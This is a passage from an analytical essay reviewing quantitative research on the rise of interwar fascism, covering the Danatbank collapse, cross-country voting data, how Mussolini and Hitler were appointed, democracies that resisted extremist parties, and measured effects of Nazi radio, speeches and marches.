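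After Danatbank failed, incomes fell by about 8 percentage points more in the exposed cities than in the others. The Nazi vote share also rose by 2.9 points more in the exposed cities between September 1930 and July 1932. The average rise across all the cities was 17.2 points, which implies that the Nazis gained about 16 points even where Danatbank had no presence. The bank's local presence therefore accounts for a small part of the Nazi surge. The full effect of the crisis was probably larger, because the bank closures hurt every city and comparing cities cannot measure harm they all shared.

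The extra gain depended heavily on a city's past. Doerr and colleagues used two signs of earlier antisemitism, votes for antisemitic parties before the First World War and attacks on Jewish residents in any period since 1300:

| History of the city | Extra Nazi gain with Danatbank exposure |
|---|---|
| No votes for antisemitic parties | 1.9 points |
| Some votes for antisemitic parties | 6.0 points |
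| No recorded pogrom | 1.8 points |
| Recorded pogrom | 6.1 points |

In cities without Danatbank exposure, an antisemitic past did not generally make the Nazi vote rise faster, although the party often started from a higher level there. The vote rose faster where the two were combined. This resembles Stenner's formula, in which a threat most affects people with a particular predisposition. But this is a pattern among cities, fewer than a quarter of which had voted for antisemitic parties, and it does not prove that the antisemitic residents were the ones who changed their votes.

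Dresdner Bank's failure reduced local incomes by about as much as Danatbank's did, but it brought the Nazis few additional votes. Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and the Nazi press presented him as the man who had ruined Germany. Dresdner Bank had Jewish managers too, but both Nazi and mainstream newspapers paid them far less attention. Joseph Goebbels, the party's head of propaganda, had told his staff to exploit the crisis as soon as it began.

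Lost income seems to explain little of Danatbank's effect on votes. When Doerr and colleagues removed the part due to falling city incomes, at least nine tenths of the effect remained. They had income figures only for 1928 and 1934, though, and these would not measure people's shock at seeing a queue outside the bank that held their savings. Fear could explain part of the remaining effect, but Dresdner Bank's customers must have been frightened too.

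### Crises in other countries

Germany was an extreme case, and in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013) asked whether its experience was typical. They collected data on 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939. For convenience, they call any extreme-right party that wanted to replace the political system "fascist", a looser definition than Griffin's or Paxton's.

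Such parties did better after several years of poor economic growth, but a single bad year made no reliable difference. Where a fascist party already had some votes, a drop of about 13 percentage points in growth over the previous three years was associated with a rise of 1.75 points in its vote share. Slow growth did not help Communist parties in general, even though the Depression looked like the collapse of capitalism that they had predicted. De Bromhead and colleagues attribute this partly to Moscow, which in 1928 told Communists to treat social democrats as their main enemy.

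A country's history mattered more to the fascist vote than its religious or ethnic divisions. After 1929 the fascist vote rose by about 2.5 percentage points in countries that had won the First World War or stayed out of it, and by more than 8 points in those that had lost, even excluding Germany. In countries that had been democracies before 1914, the rise was less than 1.5 points and economic growth had hardly any effect.

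Economic decline accounts for only about a fifth to two fifths of the rise in Germany's extreme-right vote between 1928 and 1932. Three-year growth fell from 18% to minus 16% over that period. In a country that had not been a democracy before 1914, a fall of that size predicts a 7.8-point rise in the extreme-right vote. The actual rise was about 40 points if the DNVP counts as extreme only after 1928, or 19 if it and the smaller German People's Party count as extreme throughout.

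The type of crisis may matter as well as its depth. In *Going to extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870 and found that government majorities shrank and politics became more polarised after financial crises. According to a summary of their work quoted in DeLong's (2015) *The Political Aftermath of Financial Crises*, far-right parties gained the most, and ordinary recessions and other severe shocks did not have these effects.

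De Bromhead and colleagues did not separate financial crises from other slumps, and in the early 1930s many countries had both. The two findings are therefore compatible, and the one on financial crises fits the German evidence about Danatbank. A deep recession threatens people's livelihoods whatever its cause, but after a banking crisis people can also blame the bankers and, often, the government that rescued them.

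### Does fear explain the pattern?

Much of this appears to support the claim that mass fear draws people to fascism. Shopkeepers, who still had something to lose, turned to the Nazis, while the unemployed, who had already lost their jobs, mostly turned to the left. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues similarly describe Nazi voters as people just above the poorest who had more to lose from higher taxes and spending cuts.

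But the people with the most reason to fear unemployment were workers in places where it was already high, and King and colleagues found that these workers behaved more like the unemployed than like shopkeepers. Many shopkeepers had also already lost much of their income, so they were not only worried about the future. The important difference seems to have been between people who owned a business, or worked in a family one, and people who depended on wages from an employer. If fear moved the shopkeepers, it was probably fear of something more specific than poverty, such as having to give up the shop and work for a large firm, which is close to what Fromm had in mind.

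Fear also does not explain which party people chose. In 1932, a frightened shopkeeper and a frightened factory worker on the same street would probably have voted for parties that wanted to destroy each other. To predict their votes, one has to know what the parties were offering.

None of these studies measured emotion. Comparisons between places would also miss a fear that affected the whole country, because it would have raised the Nazi vote everywhere instead of creating differences between districts. King and colleagues deliberately set aside the national swing, which accounts for most of the Nazi gain. Fear could have caused much of that swing, but so could anger or hope, and district returns cannot be used to distinguish between them.

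Other explanations don't depend on any particular emotion. Voters often judge a government by its results and vote it out when times are bad. In Germany they had few respectable alternatives, because the Centre led the government and the Social Democrats had tolerated it. The Nazis, by contrast, had never held national office. Specific policies mattered too. In March 1930 the Nazis published a detailed farm programme, and their support among farm workers in Protestant areas jumped at the next election. King and colleagues make a good case for self-interest but are slightly overconfident in it. They object that theories based on social class can be adjusted to fit any result, but their own theory is open to the same objection because it explains Protestant and Catholic voters by different sets of incentives.

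Self-interest also poorly explains why the two banks' failures affected voting differently. A worker whose employer depended on Dresdner Bank had about as much reason to fear for his job, or to punish the government, as one whose employer depended on Danatbank. The Nazis gained noticeably more votes only where the failed bank was Danatbank, whose Jewish head they had made notorious, and they gained the most where antisemitism had a long history. Blame explains this pattern better than fear or self-interest does, and it is closer to what affective intelligence theory would call anger, the response to a familiar enemy.

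### Countries that the Depression did not topple

Hardship on the German scale did not always produce a fascist movement. Doerr and colleagues note that the United States was the only other major industrial country with a comparably severe slump. The tables in de Bromhead and colleagues' study show how differently countries voted:

| Country | Extreme-right vote in the last election before the Depression | Highest share afterwards |
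|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.6% | 43.2% (1932) |
| Romania | 1.2% | 25.1% (1937) |
| Hungary | 3.8% | 22.8% (1939) |
| Belgium | 0% | 18.6% (1936) |
| Netherlands | 0% | 4.2% (1937) |
| Sweden | 0% | 0.7% (1936) |
| Britain | 0% | 0% |
| United States | 0% | 0% |

The later German figure combines the Nazis with the DNVP. In Romania, Hungary and Belgium, the extremist vote peaked several years after the worst of the slump, which makes the peak harder to attribute to the slump alone.

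The zeros for Britain and the United States exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Oswald Mosley's British Union of Fascists had thousands of members but did not contest the 1935 general election. The voting systems in both countries also gave small parties little chance of winning seats, and de Bromhead and colleagues found some evidence that such barriers reduced the extreme-right vote. Still, neither country had anything like the Nazi party. Britain's slump was much milder than Germany's, so the United States is the better test.

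Americans punished their government by replacing Herbert Hoover with Franklin Roosevelt, the candidate of an established opposition party. King and colleagues mention two further explanations. The political scientists Sidney Verba and Kay Lehman Schlozman argued that Americans' belief in individual effort and their optimism about the future took the place of radical politics. The economist Roger Myerson pointed to defects in Germany's constitution. The United States had also been a democracy long before 1914 and had been on the winning side in the war. Because it had all these advantages at once, the American case cannot show which of them mattered most.

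A severe economic crisis is not enough to bring fascists to power. The Depression was not necessary either, since Mussolini became prime minister seven years before it began. Belgium shows that a long democratic history and victory in the First World War do not always keep support for the extreme right low. It had been on the winning side and had held parliamentary elections since the 1830s, yet parties of the extreme right won almost a fifth of the vote there in 1936. They did not take over the government, and Belgian democracy lasted until the German army invaded in 1940.

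## How fascists were handed power, and where they were kept out

Neither Mussolini nor Hitler won a majority in a free election before taking office. Mussolini's party held 35 of the 535 seats in the Italian parliament when the king made him prime minister. Hitler had far more support, but he lost the presidential election of April 1932 to Hindenburg by 37% to 53%. The Depression helps explain how the Nazis became large enough to be worth bargaining with, but not why the men who controlled the appointment chose Hitler when they had alternatives.

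### Rome, October 1922

In November 1919 Italy's Socialist Party won 32.3% of the vote, about twice its share before the war, and became the largest party in parliament. It had opposed the war, and its programme was "to do as in Russia". Workers occupied factories across the country in September 1920. In local elections later that year, the Socialists went from controlling 300 municipalities to about 2,100. Landowners who were used to running their districts now faced Socialist councillors who wanted to tax them more and settle their disputes with farm workers.

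*War, Socialism, and the Rise of Fascism* (Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues, 2022) quotes reports from government prefects on how the landowners responded. In Pavia, their association gave the local Fascists a lot of money in exchange for protection against strikes. In Montefiascone, north of Rome, landowners funded a new Fascist branch with 220 members. After the Socialists won the council election in Bologna in November 1920, Fascists provoked a fight and killed ten of them, and the prefect dissolved the council. Squads then used the same method elsewhere. By October 1922, Fascists had committed at least 2,120 acts of political violence, including 709 killings.

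Italy's liberal prime minister, Giovanni Giolitti, put Fascists on his joint electoral list in 1921 because he wanted a conservative majority against the left. This made the Fascists respectable, but the Socialists kept most of their seats, and Giolitti resigned that summer without his majority.

In late October 1922 about 25,000 fascists marched on Rome. Prime Minister Luigi Facta wanted to send troops, who could probably have dispersed the marchers. King Victor Emmanuel III refused, and Facta resigned. The king first asked Antonio Salandra, a conservative former prime minister, to form a government, but Mussolini would not serve under him. On 29 October the king asked Mussolini to form a coalition with liberal and Catholic ministers.

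The king later gave several reasons for giving in to the Fascists, including a wish to avoid bloodshed and doubts about the army, and it is still unclear which mattered most. Fear of a socialist revolution is not the obvious candidate, because the Communists had split from the Socialists in January 1921 and two years of violence had left both parties much weaker. The fear of 1920 better explains the Fascists' growth than the king's decision two years later.

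### War deaths and the red scare

Historians have long argued about whether fear of socialism drove the Fascist party's growth. Simply comparing towns is misleading, because people in a left-wing town both vote Socialist and dislike Fascists, which hides any backlash among their neighbours. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore needed something that raised the Socialist vote more or less by accident.

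The researchers used deaths in the First World War, because families who had lost sons had reason to vote for the party that had opposed the war, and a town's losses depended a good deal on which battles its men happened to fight in. Using the military roll of honour, they counted the dead foot soldiers from each of 5,775 municipalities and divided by the male population. They left out volunteers and assault troops, who may have come from unusually patriotic places. Among towns in the same province whose men had served in the same regiments, death rates had no clear link to any of 16 earlier characteristics, including literacy, strikes and the Socialist vote in 1913.

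The calculation is then a division:

effect of the Socialist vote on fascism = effect of war deaths on fascism ÷ effect of war deaths on the Socialist vote

In the version with the most adjustments, a town with one standard deviation more war deaths had a Socialist vote 0.10 standard deviations higher and about 0.05 standard deviations more Fascist violence. Dividing 0.05 by 0.10 gives an effect of 0.5. Acemoglu and colleagues applied estimates of this kind to the whole rise in the Socialist vote between 1913 and 1919, which was 15.6 percentage points:

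| Measure of Fascist strength | Average | Amount linked to the Socialist rise |
|---|---|---|
| Violent acts per 1,000 people, 1920–22 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| Chance of a local party branch, 1921 | 14.5% | 7.9 points |
| Fascist vote, 1921 | 5.1% | 1.3 points |
| Fascist vote, 1924 | 61.9% | 8 points |

The red scare seems to account for most of the violence, half of the branches and a modest part of the vote. The paper's introduction attributes about a quarter of the Fascist vote by 1924 to the red scare, but 8 percentage points out of 62 is closer to an eighth.

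The division works only if war deaths affected fascism solely through the Socialist vote. Deaths might also have produced bitter nationalist veterans, but towns with more deaths did not vote more for nationalists in 1919 or put up more war memorials. A better check is to look at towns where the Socialists had hardly any support, since any direct effect of war deaths on fascism should appear there too. Acemoglu and colleagues found no such effect.

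The results are less solid than they look in the table. The margin of error on the violence estimate runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the one on the 1921 vote includes zero. When the researchers used the Spanish flu or a drought instead of war deaths, they found no clear link to violence. Violence is also a flawed measure of backlash, because squads that hunted socialists had to go where the socialists were. Some of the violence would have followed the Socialist vote even if nobody had feared a revolution. The result for party branches is less open to this objection.

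Landowners appear to have mattered a great deal. The Socialist vote had a much stronger effect on Fascist violence, Fascist branches and the 1921 Fascist vote in places with a landowners' association. By 1924 the associations no longer made a difference, but the presence of business owners and people living off investments did. Large donations to the Fascist party followed a high Socialist vote only where these groups were numerous or organised. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main one, because landowners did not form associations at random.

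Most of the Fascists' new voters probably came from the existing right and centre. The Socialists lost about 780,000 votes between 1919 and 1924. Even if all of these went to the Fascists, they would make up only 17% of the Fascist total. The Catholic party and the traditional right lost 2.16 million.

### Berlin, January 1933

After the election of November 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held 296 of the 584 seats in the Reichstag, so the other parties combined fell short of a majority. Hindenburg had already refused twice that year to make Hitler chancellor on Hitler's terms. In December he appointed a general, Kurt von Schleicher, as chancellor. Schleicher tried to split the Nazi party and failed. In late January he asked permission to dissolve the Reichstag and postpone the next election beyond the 60 days the constitution allowed. Hindenburg refused, and Schleicher resigned.

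Papen, whom Schleicher had replaced as chancellor, had been secretly negotiating with Hitler. He offered the president a cabinet with Hitler as chancellor, Papen as vice-chancellor and conservatives in most of the posts. This would give a conservative government the Nazis' votes in the Reichstag. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *The Nazi "seizure of power" Badge*, Papen boasted that within two months they would have pushed Hitler "so far into the corner that he will squeal".

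Alfred Hugenberg, the DNVP's leader, was warier because Hitler insisted on new elections. According to Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic*, rumours of a military coup by Schleicher sped up the talks. Hitler then won Hugenberg over by promising that the cabinet would stay the same whatever the result.

Only two other Nazis joined the cabinet. Wilhelm Frick became interior minister, and Hermann Göring became a minister without portfolio and acting interior minister of Prussia. The Prussian post gave Göring command of the police in a state with about three fifths of Germany's population. Papen had made this possible the previous July, when he removed Prussia's elected government by emergency decree.

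Many people shared his confidence. German History in Documents and Images' *Hitler becomes Chancellor (February 2, 1933)* quotes a *New York Times* report that people regarded Hitler as "a prisoner of von Papen, Hugenberg, and 'the Generals'".

Hindenburg could have postponed the election or left Schleicher in office as a caretaker. Either choice would have kept an unpopular general in power, and postponing the election would have broken the constitution. But the economy was starting to recover and the Nazi vote had just fallen, so a delay of even six months might have changed a lot.

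### From the appointment to the Enabling Act

Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag on 1 February, and three days later he signed a decree that let the government ban newspapers and meetings. On 22 February Göring enrolled about 50,000 men as auxiliary police, most of them from the SA and the SS, another Nazi paramilitary force. Men who had been fighting the left in the streets could now arrest their opponents with state authority. The party could also use state radio for its campaign.

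Police caught a young Dutch communist inside the burning Reichstag on 27 February, and the government called the fire the signal for a communist uprising. The next day, Hindenburg issued a decree suspending civil liberties, including free speech, freedom of assembly and the privacy of letters and telephone calls. The decree allowed the police to hold people indefinitely without charge and the national government to take over the powers of the federal states. It had no end date and remained in force until 1945.

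The intimidation changed few votes on 5 March. The Social Democrats won almost as many as in November, and the Centre's share barely changed. Even the Communists, whose leaders were in prison or in hiding, lost only about a fifth of their voters. In Italy in 1921, the Socialists likewise kept most of their seats in a campaign that left dozens of people dead. In both countries the violence did more damage to opposition parties' work between elections, such as holding meetings, printing newspapers and running town halls. By 1924, after three more years of violence, the Italian Socialists had lost over 40% of their 1919 vote, although some of their supporters may have stayed at home.

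The Nazis and the DNVP now had a bare majority, but the Enabling Act changed the constitution, so it needed two thirds of the vote. When the Reichstag met on 23 March, SA men stood in the corridors and chanted outside. None of the 81 Communist deputies could attend, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were in prison, in exile or otherwise absent. The other 94 Social Democrats voted no, and the remaining 444 deputies present voted yes.

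The Centre Party's votes mattered more to the passage of the Enabling Act than the arrests of deputies, which people often say carried the vote. If all 647 elected deputies had been present and every absent one had voted no, the 444 votes in favour would still have been just over the required two thirds. Without the Centre, only about 57% of the full house would have supported the act. The Centre's leader, Ludwig Kaas, had obtained spoken promises about churches and schools, and he argued that refusing would not stop Hitler and would expose the party to reprisals. It is impossible to know how his deputies would have voted without the SA in the building.

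The conservatives who had planned to control Hitler did not last much longer than the left. Hugenberg resigned from the cabinet in June, and his party dissolved itself the same week.

### Finland and Belgium

Democracies elsewhere faced similar movements and survived. Giovanni Capoccia's *Defending Democracy* (2001) studies three survivors where extremist parties had been strongest in parliament. These parties held about a third of the seats in Finland and Czechoslovakia, and almost a quarter in Belgium. The book focuses on what Capoccia calls border parties, the mainstream parties politically closest to the extremists. Because border parties are losing voters to the extremists, they are tempted to leave the centre and ally with them. The Italian liberals did this in 1921, and Germany's DNVP moved towards the Nazis after 1928. If the border party stays with the centre, the government has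 the votes to act.

Finland's Lapua movement began in late 1929 as a violent campaign against communists, and much of the Finnish establishment supported it. Under pressure from the movement, parliament passed laws that drove the Communists out of public life in 1930 and 1931. The Agrarians and most other non-socialist parties then turned against Lapua, whose members had already kidnapped a former president. When Lapua attempted an armed uprising in early 1932, the army stayed loyal, and President Per Evind Svinhufvud used the new emergency powers against the movement and then banned it. Svinhufvud also opposed the left, and a few weeks later his associates helped found a milder nationalist movement, which extremists took over within a month.

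The Finnish case supports the claim about elite fear. Conservatives tolerated Lapua while they feared the Communists and dropped it once the Communists were gone. Finland remained a democracy, but one that excluded the Communists.

There was less violence in Belgium. The Rexists, an authoritarian Catholic party under the young publisher Léon Degrelle, won about 11% of the seats in May 1936, a larger share than Mussolini's party held when he took office. Almost all their votes came from the Catholic Party. Some of that party's politicians wanted an alliance with the Rexists, but its leaders refused. King Leopold III summoned the heads of the quarrelling factions and pressed them into a coalition of Catholics, Liberals and Socialists under Paul van Zeeland. The coalition banned a Rexist rally and kept Degrelle off state radio.

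In April 1937 Degrelle forced a by-election in Brussels as a challenge to the government, and the prime minister, van Zeeland, stood against him. Every other party, including the Communists, supported van Zeeland. He won about three quarters of the vote, and Rex never recovered from the defeat.

Capoccia does not think special laws against extremists explain why some countries kept fascists out of power, since Germany had such laws too. A government also needs a coalition willing to use them, and in Finland and Belgium the head of state wanted them used as well.

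### Conservative parties and old democracies

Whether conservatives hold firm may depend on how good they are at winning elections, as the Harvard political scientist Ziblatt argues in *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017). In a Harvard Gazette interview, *The rocky road to democracy* (2017), he calls elites' fear of democracy the biggest barrier to making it last. His main example is Lord Salisbury, who thought in the 1860s that giving workers the vote would ruin people like him. By the 1880s he was leading a Conservative Party with professional organisers and a mass membership, and he had learned that he could win. He still disliked democracy in principle, but he no longer had much reason to fear it.

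German conservatives never built such a party. They relied on pressure groups, which ended up controlling them. As a result, according to the review of Ziblatt's book in Pocket's *Why Do Democracies Fail*, they were "too weak to say yes" to democracy and saw losing control of the state in 1918 as a catastrophe. British Conservatives, by contrast, could regard a Labour government as a temporary nuisance.

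Unlike a theory based on fear alone, this one explains why similar fears led to different behaviour. It fits Italy too, where Giolitti's liberals had no mass party. Belgium fits less well. Ziblatt counts it among the countries with strong conservative parties, but Capoccia describes the Catholic Party of 1936 as divided and close to splitting, and it still refused the alliance. Cause and effect are also uncertain, since British conservatives may have built a strong party because democracy came to them slowly and without a lost war.

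Age also seems to have protected democracies. Cornell, Møller and Skaaning (2017), in *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years*, identified 44 periods of democracy worldwide between 1918 and 1939, of which 27 ended in breakdown. For Europe and the former British settler colonies, they divided countries by whether they had held competitive elections for at least ten years before the First World War:

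| | Survived | Broke down |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten years of democracy before the war | 12 | 0 |
| Less than ten years | 3 | 12 |

The three newer democracies that survived were Sweden, Finland and Czechoslovakia, though Czechoslovakia's lasted only until Germany began to dismember the country in 1938. In the statistical analysis, economic crisis on its own was not an important cause of democratic breakdown. Older democracies survived the Depression, and many new ones had collapsed before it began.

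Cornell and colleagues use Denmark to show how this worked. On 30 January 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor, three of the four main Danish parties agreed on a large package of measures against the slump. When the Conservatives' youth wing began to wear fascist-style uniforms, the party's leader had the heads of the youth wing replaced. The Danish Nazis won 1.9% of the vote in 1939.

But the older democracies were also richer and had stronger civil societies, and most had won the war or stayed out of it, so the table cannot show that age itself protected them. It also counts only breakdowns, not slow declines. Venezuela had been a democracy for about 40 years when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, but its democracy then slowly declined.

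### Fear, ambition and misjudgement

In Italy, conservatives helped the Fascists more where the left was strong, which fits the claim that elites acted out of fear. This is the best evidence so far for any of the claims about fear. But it concerns provincial landowners and businessmen, and the men who put Mussolini and Hitler in office had more mixed motives. Papen certainly wanted to keep the left out of power. An army-backed cabinet would have done that too, but it would not have made him vice-chancellor or given him revenge on Schleicher.

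Hitler's appointment required misjudgement as well as fear. Fear made conservatives look for allies against the left, and they chose Hitler because they thought they could control him. Hugenberg did not expect to lose his party five months after agreeing to the coalition.

Politicians in the surviving democracies made the same mistake but were luckier. In Czechoslovakia, right-wing Agrarians planned to bring a Sudeten German nationalist party into government as a junior partner with "fifteen or twenty seats". President Tomáš Masaryk decided not to ban the party because he expected parliament to moderate it. In the 1935 election, the party won about two thirds of the Sudeten German vote and came within one seat of being the largest in the country. It was then obviously too big to control, and the plan lost most of its appeal. Papen had no such warning, but he should have seen the danger anyway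 because the Nazis were already the largest party in Germany.

These cases show that fascists can take power without a majority, and that a fascist movement with real support can fail to take it. The cases are much less useful for estimating risk. Even if each of the twelve older democracies had had a 20% chance of breaking down, independently of the others, there would still have been about a 7% chance that all twelve survived.

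The democracies that survived also faced an easier problem than Germany did. Belgian Catholics who refused to work with Rex still had a comfortable majority with the Liberals and Socialists. If Papen and Hugenberg had refused to work with Hitler in January 1933, they would have had no majority and no popular alternative to offer. Their refusal would only have kept him out of office for a while, but his party was losing votes and short of money, so a delay might have been enough.

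## Measured effects of interwar propaganda

Papen and Hugenberg bargained with Hitler because millions of people had voted for him, and the Nazis gave their propaganda much of the credit. In August 1933 Goebbels said that the party could not have taken power without the radio, although Nazis had spoken on German radio only four times before Hitler became chancellor. The party's rise does not show that its propaganda worked, though historians have often inferred this. The Depression would have brought the party votes anyway, and a growing party can afford more posters and rallies. To measure the effect, researchers have to compare people who heard or saw the propaganda with similar people who did not.

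### Radio reception as a natural experiment

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares districts by how well a radio would have worked there. Comparing radio owners with everyone else would have been misleading, because the monthly fee alone cost an unskilled worker about four hours' pay. Listeners were therefore richer than average and would probably have voted differently even without a radio. The study uses the location and power of each transmitter, and an engineering model of how radio waves cross hills and plains, to predict the signal in more than 900 districts. Two similar districts could have different reception because one was further from a transmitter or behind a hill. More households paid for a radio where the model predicted a stronger signal.

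Radio reception was only partly an accident of geography. Much of Germany is too flat for hills alone to create enough variation in reception, so Adena and colleagues also had to use distance from transmitters. Broadcasters put these near big cities to reach the most listeners, so districts with good reception tended to be more urban. The researchers adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large city, religion, occupation, unemployment and votes in 1924, and they compared districts only with others in the same region.

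If these adjustments worked, good radio reception should not predict votes cast before radio carried politics. From 1926 a regulation banned political broadcasts, and stations kept to music, plays, lectures and weather until 1929. Adena and colleagues ran 120 tests on elections between 1920 and 1928. Four were statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance.

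The best evidence comes from the fact that the broadcasts changed sides while the transmitters hardly changed. In simplified form, the researchers estimated this equation for 1930 and again for 1933:

change in Nazi vote since the last election = a + b × radio exposure + adjustments

Radio exposure is the predicted percentage of households with a radio subscription, and b is the change in the Nazi vote, in percentage points, for each extra point of exposure. The coefficient b should have changed sign between the two years if the broadcasts mattered, but stayed negative in both if districts with good reception had been turning against the Nazis for some other reason.

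### The same transmitters under two governments

In 1929 the government began to use radio to campaign against a Nazi-backed referendum on war reparations. Political broadcasts then became more common and favoured the government. In the 1930 campaign every major party got airtime except the Nazis and the Communists. After Hitler's appointment the Nazis kept all other parties off the air except their coalition partner, the DNVP. Hitler spoke on the radio 16 times in five weeks.

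The effect of radio reversed too:

| Election | Slant of the broadcasts | b | Average exposure | Estimated effect on the Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | For the government | −0.217 | 18.8% | −4.1 points |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis | +0.128 | 22.8% | +2.9 points |

The last column is b multiplied by average exposure. It implies that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. The second difference is small, but the Nazis and the DNVP together won only about 52% in that election, so without radio they might have just missed a majority, although they needed the Centre's votes for the Enabling Act either way.

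These national totals are less reliable than the comparison between districts. They are estimates for a Germany with no radio, but even the district with the fewest radios in 1931 had about four subscriptions per 100 households. The March 1933 election also took place amid mass arrests, which would distort the result if repression was heavier where reception was good.

Adena and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates. A persuasion rate is the share of people persuaded to do something, out of those in the audience who would not have done it anyway. Suppose 1,000 voters hear a broadcast, 400 of them would have voted for the party regardless, and 30 of the other 600 decide to vote for it because of the broadcast. The persuasion effect is 3 percentage points (30 of 1,000), but the persuasion rate is 5% (30 of 600).

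The persuasion rate was 36.8% for the message not to vote for extremists in 1930 and 9.8% for the message to vote Nazi in 1933. Both figures assume that four voters listened per radio subscription. Putting people off a party is easier than winning them over to one, since people who are put off can simply not vote. The Nazi campaign was also short and aimed at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio.

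Radio seems to have had a larger effect on party membership. It had no clear effect on who joined in 1932, but Adena and colleagues attribute 58% of the new members of early 1933 to Nazi broadcasts. By then, joining made sense for people's careers, so the broadcasts may have persuaded them that the Nazis were right or only informed them that the Nazis were now in power.

Adena and colleagues conclude that keeping extremists off the air can protect a young democracy. The results for 1930 support this, but the policy also left Hitler a radio system already under government control. In the second half of 1932, a few months before he took power, the government put the regional broadcasting companies under the interior ministry and ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour".

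In the United States, private companies owned the radio stations, and an opponent of the government could buy airtime. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, mixed attacks on bankers and communists with antisemitism and sympathy for fascism. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, he had about 30 million regular listeners in a country of 122 million. CBS dropped him in 1931 because he had become too political, but he made contracts with individual stations and was on more than 30 by 1934.

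In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021), Wang used radio signal strength to study Coughlin's effect on the 1936 presidential election, in which Coughlin campaigned against Franklin Roosevelt. According to sciencenews.dk's summary, *Tianyi Wang*, one standard deviation more exposure to Coughlin's programme reduced Roosevelt's vote share by about two percentage points. In the American Economic Association interview *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang put the persuasion rate at about 28%, compared with about 11% in an earlier study of Fox News.

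Roosevelt still won by a landslide, and William Lemke, the candidate Coughlin supported, got less than 2% of the vote. As in Germany in 1930, radio was better at turning listeners against a politician than at building support for a new party.

### Hitler's speeches

Before 1933 the Nazis relied on meetings and marches. Many German states banned Hitler from speaking in public in 1925, evidently because the authorities thought his speeches were effective. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, and over the next six years he made 455 public appearances before a total audience of at least 4.5 million.

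Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, looked for the effect of these appearances on votes in about 1,000 counties and towns. They counted a place as exposed if its centre was within 10 kilometres of a speech. Hitler's staff did not choose venues at random. They preferred populous places and, once he began to campaign by plane in 1932, places near an airfield. Selb and Munzert therefore used these factors, along with the previous Nazi vote, the strength of the local party and visits by Goebbels, to calculate how likely Hitler was to visit each place. They matched each place he visited with one that was about as likely to get a visit but did not, and then calculated:

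effect of a visit = change in the Nazi vote where Hitler spoke − change in the matched places

Most of the estimates were within one percentage point of zero, and few were distinguishable from it. Several visits to a place had no larger effect than one, and rallies of more than 20,000 people had no larger effect than small ones. Without the matching, the speeches would have looked harmful to the party, because Hitler tended to speak in cities, where the Nazi vote was growing more slowly.

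The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. According to IFLScience, Hitler's rallies gained him one to two percentage points in the areas where he held them, far too little to win.

In 1930 Hitler's visits seem to have reduced turnout by 2.4 percentage points and hurt mainly the Communists, without raising the Nazi vote. Selb and Munzert suspect that Nazi violence around the rallies kept opponents at home. Their explanation fits the claim about intimidation, but the pattern did not recur in later elections.

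### Marches through Hamburg

The Nazis thought that open-air events won votes nearby. *Going Viral*, by Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025), tested this by studying two Nazi marches through Hamburg on 17 and 20 April 1932, a week after the presidential election. About 13,000 people marched, and the second march was by torchlight. The researchers took the routes from police files and newspapers, and used the city's address book to locate some 400,000 households and assign them to 622 polling stations. They then compared the change in the Nazi vote near the routes with the change further away.

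After the marches, the Nazi vote rose by about one percentage point more at a polling station whose voters all lived within 200 metres of the route than at one whose voters all lived further away, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 1.6 points. Before the marches, it had been changing at about the same rate in both kinds of area. The average rise across the city was 5.6 points, so the marches explain only a small part of it, but the difference between the areas remained in March 1933. Turnout did not change, which suggests that the marches changed how people voted rather than whether they did.

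The Nazis may have chosen wide, central streets whose residents were about to turn to the party anyway. To check this, Caprettini and colleagues simulated 500 pairs of marches, similar to the real ones in length and in how much they followed wide streets, and adjusted for how often each polling station was near a simulated march. The estimated effect hardly changed, although it became less precise.

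### What the audience already believed

The average for Hamburg hides losses as well as gains. The marches helped the Nazis in areas where they already had more than about 29% of the vote, and seem to have hurt them where they had less. Caprettini and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of polling stations:

| Nazi vote in April 1932 | Blue-collar share | Crossed the upper limit by July, on the route | Crossed it by July, elsewhere |
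|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20% | 50% | 38% | 44% |
| 35–40% | 26% | 77% | 66% |

In the first row, for example, 38% of the polling stations on the route had a Nazi vote above 20% by July, compared with 44% of those off it. These areas were working-class, with many Communist voters, while the areas in the second row had more shopkeepers and white-collar workers. The uniformed columns apparently repelled voters in the working-class areas but impressed those in the second row.

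Radio had a similar effect under the dictatorship. Because elections no longer revealed public opinion, Adena and colleagues used two other measures for the later 1930s and early 1940s: the number of Jews deported from each city before 1942, often after neighbours had denounced them, and the number of antisemitic letters residents sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. On average, a radio signal one standard deviation stronger increased deportations by 21% and letters by 22%.

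The researchers then divided cities that had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century by whether residents had attacked Jews during the Black Death. The radio effect was roughly three times the average in cities where they had. In the other cities, a stronger signal reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%.

Adena and colleagues think that listeners who knew the broadcasts were false came to distrust the regime more, and may have become more willing to hide Jews. They also argue that the backlash rules out the possibility that radio worked only by signalling that persecution would go unpunished. Such a signal should have increased persecution everywhere or had no effect, but it should not have reduced it. The argument is good, but the evidence is thin in places. The average city sent fewer than two letters in four years, and a pogrom in 1349 is a very indirect measure of what people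 believed in 1937. The researchers found a similar pattern, without the backlash, when they used votes for an extreme nationalist party in 1924 instead of the pogrom.

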